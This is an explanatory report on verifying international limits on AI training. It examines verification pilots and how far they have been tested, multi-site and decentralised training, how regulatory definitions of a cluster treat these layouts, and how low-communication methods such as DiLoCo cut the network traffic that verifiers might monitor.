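# Distributed and low-communication training and what AI verification pilots can show

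## What a verification pilot tests and what a readiness claim says

AI verification means checking that owners of AI computing hardware use it only in ways that a law, contract or treaty allows. Many proposals for it concern training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Researchers have begun to test methods for detecting large-scale training from the outside, for example from the current that chips draw or the volume of data that passes between them. These tests have used small amounts of hardware in one place. The largest training runs use far more chips, and developers can also spread one run over several data centres (distributed training). Some ways of doing so need far less communication between chips than ordinary training does (low-communication training). A method that works on one server in a laboratory may not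 work on these runs, and governments would want to know whether it does before signing an agreement.

### What an agreement might restrict

According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that experts see this risk as the reason the companies want government involved, since someone neutral has to verify that the slowdown is real and hold every firm to the same rules at the same time.

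That calls for a rule that an outsider can check. One candidate is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold may be a total, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), or a speed, in FLOP per second. The choice matters if the other side is patient, because slower hardware can reach the same total by running longer.

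A stricter rule would forbid training on the monitored chips and allow only inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, separates the two designs. Inference-only verification is meant to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models, and could support a coordinated global pause on training. Training verification allows some training and checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. Lui thinks training verification is arguably more technically demanding. The verifier has to measure how much training took place, whereas under a pause any training at all would be a breach.

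Other rules are possible. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives the examples of checking that the model in use is one that has passed certain safety evaluations, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. But an article in War on the Rocks describes limits on training compute as the easiest to monitor, since data centres and their power sources are visible. It also recalls the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations. Negotiators based the ban on what they believed they could check, so the resulting treaty left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification.

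### The verifier and the operator

The operator runs the chips under scrutiny, and the verifier checks them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calls the operator the "prover". In its proposed scheme, the two parties first agree on a limit for the traffic between servers. The operator then installs the verifier's monitoring software on its own machines and vouches that the readings are complete and genuine, and the verifier compares the readings with the limit.

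Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an operator could easily fake all this, because the software runs on the operator's hardware. They intend it as a confidence-building measure within one country, and it may be adequate for that. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drafts a design for a much harder case, an arms-control-like agreement between rival states. A method that is good enough for a regulator and a cooperative company can be worthless between two governments that expect each other to cheat.

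In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical verification tools are not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow data centres to be turned back on for permitted work.

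### How training differs from inference

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, which training changes in many small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and software measures the error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model to calculate the gradient, which contains one number for each weight. That number gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if the weight increased slightly.

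Large runs keep many replicas, copies of the model that each train on their own share of the data, so every replica arrives at a different gradient. The replicas therefore exchange gradients over the network and average them, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce. Then comes the weight update. In its simplest form, with N replicas whose gradients are g₁ to g_N, it is:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

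Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Practical training software refines the formula but still requires the same average. Every replica applies the same change, so they all stay identical. In ordinary training, no replica can finish a step until the exchange is over.

Inference runs only the forward pass, which leaves the weights unchanged and produces no gradients to share. Replicas serving different users don't need data from each other, so a verifier could cut or throttle the links between them without interrupting the service.

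Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate how much more traffic training produces than inference. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient is about 1.34 terabytes, which a node (a group of closely connected chips) has to both send and receive at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages more than 260 gigabytes a second. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. At two bytes per token, this is about 1.4 megabytes a second, so the ratio is over 100,000 to one. The inputs are rough, but if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio would still be over 10,000 to one.

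However, this gap is between replicas. One replica of a large model can fill dozens or even a few hundred chips, which exchange data heavily in both training and inference. A meter inside that group would therefore register a lot of traffic in either case.

Some kinds of training also fall between the two categories. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, is mostly inference with a small amount of conventional training. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so there is less to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a limit on traffic might not prevent either one.

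The training cycle can also make the current that chips draw rise and fall in a regular pattern, because chips are busy during the two passes and may idle while they wait for an exchange. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the current into a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, to distinguish permitted work from hidden training.

A detection signature is a measurable pattern in power, chip activity or network traffic that a verifier takes as a sign of training. Such signatures depend on current training methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the traffic gap a "currently-true assumption" and name progress in distributed training as the main threat to it.

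### Pilots and readiness claims

In a verification pilot, engineers try out methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement before anyone relies on them. The pilot's tested range is the hardware, workloads, scale, layout and opponent behaviour that it covered. A readiness claim goes further by stating that a method works well enough for a verifier to rely on it for a specified kind of training, scale and opponent. Without those details there is little to check, because "the method detects training" could refer to a small model on four chips whose owner tries one simple trick, or to a frontier run that a hostile state is working hard to hide.

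The published trials are small. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers with two GPUs each, linked by ordinary Ethernet. Another trial used a single server with eight GPUs, and work on the power draw of whole facilities has relied on simulation. Engineers would call two linked servers a cluster, so "validated on a cluster" would be a true description of a four-GPU result but would badly mislead anyone who pictured a data centre. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives a hundred thousand chips as the scale that verification has yet to reach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list their unrealistic cluster and small models among the limits of their work. They expect similar results on better hardware, but this is a prediction rather than a measurement.

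### Three claims about compliance

A readiness claim also has to specify what the method would establish about the operator. Three possibilities recur throughout the debate, often without labels:

- **Claim A:** a declared site runs only declared work. (A declared site is a facility that the operator has reported to the verifier and opened to monitoring.)
- **Claim B:** all the declared sites together are not running a forbidden run.
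- **Claim C:** no forbidden run is happening anywhere.

Under an inference-only agreement, claim B follows if claim A holds at every declared site, because sites that do only inference cannot share a training run. This is no longer true when the agreement permits some training. Suppose the rule caps any run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and three sites each declare a separate job of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Instruments at each site could confirm that its job is the declared size. But if the three jobs share updates and produce one model, they form a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. To detect this, the verifier needs evidence about the connections between sites, or declarations that cover those connections and a way to test them.

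Claim C depends on chips that the verifier may never have seen. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored facilities, ensuring that new chips go to those facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. Claims A and B belong to the first problem, while Claim C requires solving all three. They argue that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

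They are more optimistic about monitored facilities, partly because a facility can still be shut down completely if monitoring leaves doubts. That is a reasonable basis for confidence that a verifier can control a declared site. It provides little evidence about detection signatures, because an inspector who can have the power cut does not need a signature. A shutdown also stops all the permitted work.

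### Official and joint pilots in 2026

In a trial under way in Europe, the startup Lucid Computing is fitting verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, at a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic workloads. The trial covers where the chips are, whether the jobs on them match a signed list from the operator, and which model is loaded. The targets include estimating computing from power readings to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks and detecting network traffic above approved levels.

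In an unusual arrangement, the institute rather than Lucid controls the red team (the group that tries to defeat the equipment) and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The results are to be published even if they are unflattering. This addresses a gap, since Lucid reports that Amodo, in a status survey, rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. The project lasts 18 months. If the system survives, the result will bear on claim A for sixteen chips. Lucid says that sixteen GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to a hundred thousand, and that the system cannot verify what happens on undeclared hardware.

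Amodo has its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. It uses network taps, which copy traffic to and from the chips, and recomputation, in which the verifier reruns declared work and compares the outputs. Lucid Computing also offers researchers one cabinet in a production facility in Sunnyvale, California, for work on power, network and physical checks. It guarantees no GPUs there and says the site is not a full training cluster.

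Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six companies which had signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Monitoring the safety of a known model is a different task from detecting whether an unknown one is being trained. The United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says those talks are vulnerable to concerns that include access and verification.

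Many proposals call for more work on verification. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for it, and Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, urges Britain to back the field, partly for the commercial return. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries might do research on verification that both would trust, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

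People in this field often cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. In it, American and Soviet teams measured real nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The AI trials have had to use a handful of chips at a single site as a stand-in, so it is an open question whether their results support claims about frontier training.

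## One site, several sites and the open internet

The largest training runs increasingly use several sites, and writers use the same words for different arrangements. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay on AI policy, calls any run over several data centres "decentralized", because engineers already call all training on more than one chip "distributed". Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that they think policy debates often confuse. They call training "distributed" when it runs across physically distant pools of chips under a central coordinator, and "decentralised" when it relies on computing that a community contributes, with no central body in charge.

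With slightly different names, this gives three layouts:

- A **co-located cluster** is a set of chips at one site on a fast internal network.
- **Multi-site training** is one run spread over several data centres under one operator or a few. This is what Kryś and colleagues call distributed training.
- **Decentralised training** is one run spread over many independently owned machines that communicate over the ordinary internet.

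Who coordinates a training run matters to a verifier because a coordinator can be questioned or ordered to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe two forms of central control, a single server that merges the updates and an organisation that assigns work to the machines and monitors them. A fully decentralised run would have neither. Machines would join without anyone's approval, check each other's work by cryptographic proof and carry on if some dropped out. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, nobody had achieved this, and startups were organising the known runs on scattered machines. A usable definition must therefore depend on who owns the machines and what connects them, rather than on the absence of a coordinator.

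### Distance and synchronisation

Chips can synchronise constantly or only rarely, whether they are in one building or at distant sites. Light travels through a kilometre of optical fibre in about 5 microseconds, so a distance of 1,000 km adds only 5 milliseconds each way, while a training step on a large model can take several seconds. The volume of data is a harder problem than the delay, but an operator can solve it by paying for more fibre.

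NVIDIA tested this with a language model of 340 billion weights. Its engineers first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre in Chicago. They then divided the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, where a signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back. At each step, the software combined the gradients in three stages:

1. The chips within each site added up their gradients, so that each chip held the local total for one portion of the weights.
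2. The two sites exchanged these totals and added them together.
3. The chips within each site passed the combined result to one another.

Only the totals crossed the long link, which greatly reduced the traffic on it. The software also broke the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were still calculating. The two-site run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site speed. Apart from being split between two sites, it was ordinary training, since both halves applied the same averaged gradient at every step.

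Conversely, chips in a single building can synchronise rarely. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication method, divides a run into "islands" of chips that exchange updates without waiting for one another, so a broken chip stalls only its own island. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88 per cent of its capacity on useful training, against 27 per cent for the conventional method. An operator could want that resilience even within one building, and could also want the lower traffic if a verifier were measuring it.

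| | Exchange at every step | Exchange after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| One site | Meta's Llama 3, on 16,000 GPUs in one building | Possible on any cluster, for example to tolerate chip failures |
| Several sites | Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn | Google DeepMind's 12-billion-weight model, across four US regions |

A verifier who knows where the chips are still doesn't know how often they exchange data. Engineers can study infrequent synchronisation on a single cluster, but they would learn nothing about it from a test between two distant sites that synchronise at every step.

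### What developers do now

According to Kryś and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, but the exact distances between the centres are not public. Google's sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, give some idea. In 2024 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that three of them are about 15 miles from each other and another is about 50 miles away.

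Meta has published the most detail. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report that the company moved from one building for Llama 3 to more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4, and has run jobs of that size across buildings ever since. Each building works on its own share of the data. Gradients and weights cross between buildings at every step, mostly while the chips are doing other calculations. Only 11.3 per cent of total traffic crosses between buildings. Operations that need constant exchange, such as splitting a single layer's arithmetic over many chips, stay within one zone of a building.

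Meta's next models may need millions of GPUs, more than any single location can power, so its engineers are preparing to train across regions more than 200 km apart. They imitated the distance by connecting clusters of H100 GPUs through spools holding up to 500 km of fibre. They ran these experiments on models with 17 and 40 billion weights, and used a simulator to study training on 100,000 GPUs. So far, the engineers have considered only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, which rules out synchronising less often. Other methods would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the models.

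Li and colleagues found that dividing the data between buildings suits dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, have far more gradient data to exchange. As the number of experts grows, it becomes better to put different layers of the model in different buildings. No building then holds a complete replica, and the buildings exchange intermediate results, passed forward and then backward through the layers. A verifier looking for a bulk exchange of gradients on the link between two sites might therefore not find one, even if the sites were training a model together at full speed.

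Microsoft works over longer distances. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, GeekWire reported, and a private fibre network joins them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the network's dedicated fibre at 120,000 miles and describes the sites as working on one job. Mark Russinovich, an executive at Microsoft's cloud business, says that training now needs several data centres, and the company says it puts them in different regions because of land and power. Microsoft's account explains what the network is for but doesn't name a model that the two sites trained together. Other sites could also take part, as Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the same system as connecting to older AI supercomputers and the company's wider cloud.

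The technique has also reached smaller companies. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a cloud firm had begun selling two data centres 83 km apart as one logical cluster, connected by 12 strands of leased fibre. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026), a project partner's announcement, gives the capacity as 136 terabits a second and the round trip as 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes about 0.83 milliseconds to make that trip, so the equipment adds very little delay.

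### A run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines how far synchronisation at every step could go, using a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest US power plant can supply. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. It imagined a data centre beside each plant and 4,800 km of fibre joining them in a ring.

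The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in roughly 100 days, around 100 times the total for Grok 4, the largest run at the time. Epoch AI supposed a model of 72 trillion weights and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. It then asked whether the sites could exchange gradients at every step without slowing the run by more than 5 per cent:

- **Time per step.** With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days this allows 4.8 seconds a step, so the exchange should take no more than about 0.25 seconds.
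- **Travel time.** At 5 microseconds a kilometre, a signal needs 0.024 seconds for 4,800 km.
- **Transmission time.** At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A connection of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, carries this in about 0.19 seconds.

The total is about 0.22 seconds, which is within the limit. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for installing fibre and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

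The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from experiments on smaller datasets. If batches had to be ten times smaller, a step would last about half a second and the same exchange would take nearly half as long as the calculation. More fibre would shorten the time needed to send the data, but not the time the signal takes to travel. Even with that uncertainty, the study makes it hard to argue that physics or network costs confine ordinary training to one place.

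Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and companies would have to deal with permits and regulators in many places. A future training method might also need more communication than the links could carry. But US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI thought companies would turn to many sites above 10 gigawatts, but Microsoft has already linked its sites at a smaller scale.

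### Four hard cases

If a training run uses **several buildings on one campus** and they share one fast network, they count as a co-located cluster for most purposes. But the links between buildings may be slower than those inside them. Between Meta's buildings, the links can carry only a third to an eighth of what the chips on either side could send at once, and the delay is up to four times as long as within a zone. Meta's buildings in one region can also be tens of kilometres apart, so "campus" may not be the right word for them. In practice, a verifier needs to know whether the monitoring covers every building and the cables between them. If it covers only one building of four, the verifier has a multi-site problem, even if all four are on one campus.

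**Two campuses linked by private fibre** are multi-site, even when the seller presents them as one cluster and the software runs them as one. Inspectors would need access to both campuses and a way to measure or restrict the traffic between them.

A training run on **capacity rented from three cloud firms** is also multi-site. One customer controls the run, while each firm operates its own chips and can see only its own part. Kryś and colleagues call it compute structuring when a customer divides a run this way to avoid oversight. They think monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might expose it, but that this would be difficult unless the firms shared information. Traffic between rival clouds is not suspicious in itself, since CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, advertises its work with Google Cloud as a way to train across both.

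Using volunteers' machines is the clearest case of decentralised training. The usual precedent is Folding@home, a scientific project that had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, most of them lent by the public. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that number to AI, because the project's calculations were very different from training.

### How rules define a cluster

A rule that applies to "clusters" has to specify in advance how it treats these cases. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had two reporting thresholds, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce set others. According to the text on GovInfo, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. (The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.) They also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter",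 had network connections of over 100 gigabits a second, and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the speed of about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

The cluster rule therefore depended on the meaning of "a single datacenter". Meta's buildings hold tens of thousands of GPUs each. If officials had counted each building as a separate data centre, a run on 100,000 GPUs across several of them could have involved no reportable cluster. The developer would still have had to report the model if it passed 10²⁶ operations, but that report would have depended on the developer's own count, whereas officials can visit a building full of chips.

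For foreign customers of US cloud firms, the order by default covered a model only if its training both needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster of the kind described above. A customer who split the training across several data centres, each below the size limit, would have escaped the rule. Hyperdimensional made the same criticism of customer-identity rules in general, arguing that anyone who wants to avoid a per-facility threshold can use it to decide how finely to divide the work. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct, but other drafters could easily copy its wording.

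A much stricter definition comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. States would have to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a published draft of the treaty's definitions, chips belong to one networked cluster if any of three things is true:

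- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second; or
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

Chips that are far apart can still meet the definition, because one condition is enough. Three ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would qualify. Two campuses joined by private fibre would also qualify, because the 83 km link that WEKA describes has more than 5,000 times the stated bandwidth.

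| Case | Cluster rule in Order 14110 | "Covered chip cluster" in the proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Several buildings on one campus | Covered together only if the campus counts as one data centre | Covered, by location |
| Two campuses on private fibre | Each campus assessed alone | Covered as one cluster, by bandwidth |
| Capacity at three cloud firms | Each data centre assessed alone | Covered as one cluster if the chips work together; any firm's share above 16 H100-equivalents at one site is covered anyway |
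| Volunteers' machines | Not covered | Covered on paper once the total passes 16 H100-equivalents |

The last row fits poorly with the treaty's aims. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the threshold is meant to exclude most household and personal use, and puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. On those figures, roughly 50 to 160 home computers training a model together would form a covered cluster, although each is far below the threshold on its own. Their owners would probably not know that they were part of one.

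Bandwidth is also becoming a weaker criterion. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits a second because it is slower than the connections between AI servers but faster than almost any home internet service. They assumed that training over slower links was impractical. In the same month, Douillard reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, below the figures in both definitions. Google's sites are large enough to count under the definitions by location alone. Small sites on slow links count only if their chips work together, which a verifier would first have to discover. MIRI accepts that the original wording banned such training but did not make the ban enforceable, and has since added a limit based on memory.

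### Would a few visible owners be enough?

Many researchers doubt that this will cause governments much trouble. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies could train a frontier model even by combining all the data centres they own, and governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud firms already record how much computing their customers use and how much data they send, and could pool those records to detect a customer who splits a training run among them.

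The physical evidence supports this view. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 23-site design would still draw 300 megawatts, and laying fibre between the sites would require permits and trenches across several states. Working partly from satellite images, Epoch AI has estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 769,000 H100s. Training over the ordinary internet would also be difficult. Epoch AI calculated that a business connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the gradient of a 560-million-weight model in just under a second, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Low-communication methods ease that limit, but Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt them too and stay ahead because of their hardware. If they are right, frontier runs will belong for years to a few rich owners who are easy to find.

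This is a persuasive argument about who could train a frontier model. It mainly supports claim C, that no forbidden run is happening anywhere, because it implies a limit on how much a newcomer could do in secret. It gives much less support to claim B, that the declared sites are not together carrying out a forbidden run, because knowing every site's owner, address and power supply would not expose declared jobs that secretly share updates.

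In Nvidia's test, an instrument that perfectly estimated the computing done in Chicago would have detected only half of the run. Some signals might still be useful across two sites, because each site still performed forward and backward passes and combined gradients internally at every step. That would help a verifier who only wanted to know whether any training was taking place. But the long link between sites changes when chips wait and how much data leaves the building. A method tuned on one server has not been tested under either change, and Microsoft's ownership of both sites is no evidence that it would still work.

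Parts of the objection may also weaken with time. It relies on conspicuous fibre works, but Douillard describes links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. A 12-billion-weight model is far from the frontier, so this is a reason to keep the objection under review but not to abandon it. Transformer raised a similar doubt about reinforcement learning, which needs fewer updates between chips and might one day require neither huge facilities nor new fibre. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called this highly uncertain.

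## How low-communication training works and how far it has scaled

In ordinary training, replicas of the model exchange gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed in *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication) that small language models can learn about as well when each replica trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Most later methods build on DiLoCo. The underlying idea is decades older, and engineers had already used it in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data.

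### One round of DiLoCo

A run with N replicas proceeds in rounds, and every round has five stages:

1. **Copying.** All replicas start from the same shared weights, θ. For replica m, this means θₘ = θ.
2. **Training alone.** Each replica takes H inner steps. At each step it calculates a gradient gₘ on a batch of its own data, and its inner optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes) updates its weights: θₘ ← InnerOpt(θₘ, gₘ).
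3. **Subtracting.** Each replica calculates its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. **Averaging.** The replicas exchange pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.
5. **Outer step.** A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses this average to update the shared weights: θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

The inner optimiser is usually AdamW, which adjusts the size of each change using running averages of past gradients. Each replica keeps its own running averages and doesn't send them. For the outer optimiser, Douillard, Feng and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds:

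v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v accumulates past pseudo-gradients, μ (often 0.9) sets how slowly they fade, and η is the outer learning rate.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 5.0, and two replicas finish with 4.6 and 4.8. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Without momentum and with η = 1, the new shared weight is 4.7, the plain average of the replicas' weights. With momentum, the weight moves further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Plain averaging did noticeably worse in the original experiments.

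DiLoCo uses a pseudo-gradient in place of a gradient, but Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that it is generally not the gradient of any function. The case for DiLoCo therefore rests mostly on experiments, so their scale matters.

### How much data a replica sends

At each exchange, a replica sends one number for every weight, possibly in compressed form. It does this once a round, and a round lasts for H steps. Its average traffic is therefore roughly:

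(parameters × bytes per parameter) / (H × step time × compression factor)

Independent participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (weights), over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each replica took 30 inner steps in 20 minutes, or 40 seconds a step, and compressed its updates by a factor of about 146.

- The model has 72.7 billion weights. At four bytes each, an uncompressed update is about 291 gigabytes.
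- Compression reduces this to about 2 gigabytes.
- Spread over 1,200 seconds, that is 1.7 megabytes a second, or about 13 megabits a second.

Sending the uncompressed update at every step would take about 58 gigabits a second, roughly 4,400 times as much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed bandwidth limit relies on a ratio of over 100,000 to one, which a reduction of that size would shrink to a few tens to one.

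The formula counts only what a replica sends, but in Covenant-72B every replica also downloaded the others' updates. With 20 replicas contributing, each downloaded about 38 gigabytes a round, or an average of 250 megabits a second. The totals also depend on how the updates are combined. In a common form of all-reduce, each replica sends nearly twice the size of its own update.

An average also does not show peak traffic. In basic DiLoCo, a replica sends nothing for most of the round and then sends everything at once. The formula leaves out how long the exchange takes, the downloading of training data, the full copy of the model that a late joiner needs, and the traffic between chips within one replica.

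An operator can cut traffic by raising H or compressing harder, but both changes affect how well the model learns.

### What later methods changed

**Streaming DiLoCo** (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*) reduces peak traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but less of it moves at once. For a 24-layer model divided into three-layer fragments, the peak falls eightfold.

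The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives, each replica blends it with its own copy, which has kept changing. In tests on a 500-million-weight model, delays of up to ten steps worsened the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2 per cent. Finally, the replicas send each number in only four bits.

With these changes, a model of one billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as with ordinary training, while exchanging 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. That is 400 times less, which is what the formula gives for H = 100 and a compression factor of 4. The team also simulated a model of 100 billion weights and estimated that links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second would keep the chips calculating 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training would need about 300 gigabits a second to do the same.

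**SparseLoCo** compresses updates much further. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that it was used to train models with 8 billion and 72 billion weights over the internet, the larger of which became Covenant-72B. SparseLoCo divides an update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction by a factor of 146.

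Douillard, Donchev and colleagues had found that dropping values harmed the model significantly more than sending all of them at low precision. SparseLoCo instead saves whatever it doesn't send and adds most of it to the next round's update, so a small but persistent change eventually grows large enough to send.

**Decoupled DiLoCo** lets replicas train without waiting for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adds a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The synchroniser collects a fragment from whichever replicas are ready, even if only one is, and waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It then gives more weight to replicas that have processed more data, takes the outer step and sends back the result. When a failed replica returns, it copies the current state from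 another replica.

The team used 24 fragments and H = 24, so each replica sends one fragment at every step. Any given weight is still sent only once in 24 steps, but an observer wouldn't see long gaps between exchanges.

Replicas can also use different hardware. In one test, a team trained a model of 2 billion weights on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest replicas trailed the fastest by 18 per cent before the team added further random variation. Waiting for every replica left 16 per cent of capacity idle. With no waiting, the system used all its capacity, but the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. With the short wait, the system still used all its capacity and the model scored 55.3.

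In another test, the team started with four replicas and occasionally added up to twelve more as spare chips became available. This cut the training time by 38 per cent without harming the model. The number of chips in such a run can change from day to day, so an inspector's count might soon be out of date.

In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo achieved a useful capacity of 88 per cent. Conventional training achieved 58 per cent when it could continue without the failed chips, and 27 per cent when it stopped whenever a chip failed. Google DeepMind's headline comparison uses the 27 per cent figure, so it suggests a larger advantage in handling failures than Decoupled DiLoCo has over a conventional system that can continue.

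In **gossip averaging**, each replica averages its weights with only a few others at a time, instead of every available replica's update being merged at once. Changes spread through the group over several exchanges, so the replicas stay similar but never become identical. A lost message slows the mixing without stopping the run. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, gossip averaging kept chips busier than DiLoCo on slow links, and the models learned at a similar rate. A run that relied entirely on gossip would have no central point for an inspector to look for, unlike Decoupled DiLoCo, which has a synchroniser.

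### Reinforcement learning

These methods were developed for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, and it is easier to spread over many machines because much of it is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the usual process, which divides the machines into two groups:

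1. A small group of training machines sends the current model to many generating machines.
2. The generating machines use it to attempt problems, usually several times each.
3. Software scores each attempt against the others at the same problem.
4. The training machines adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and send out a new version.

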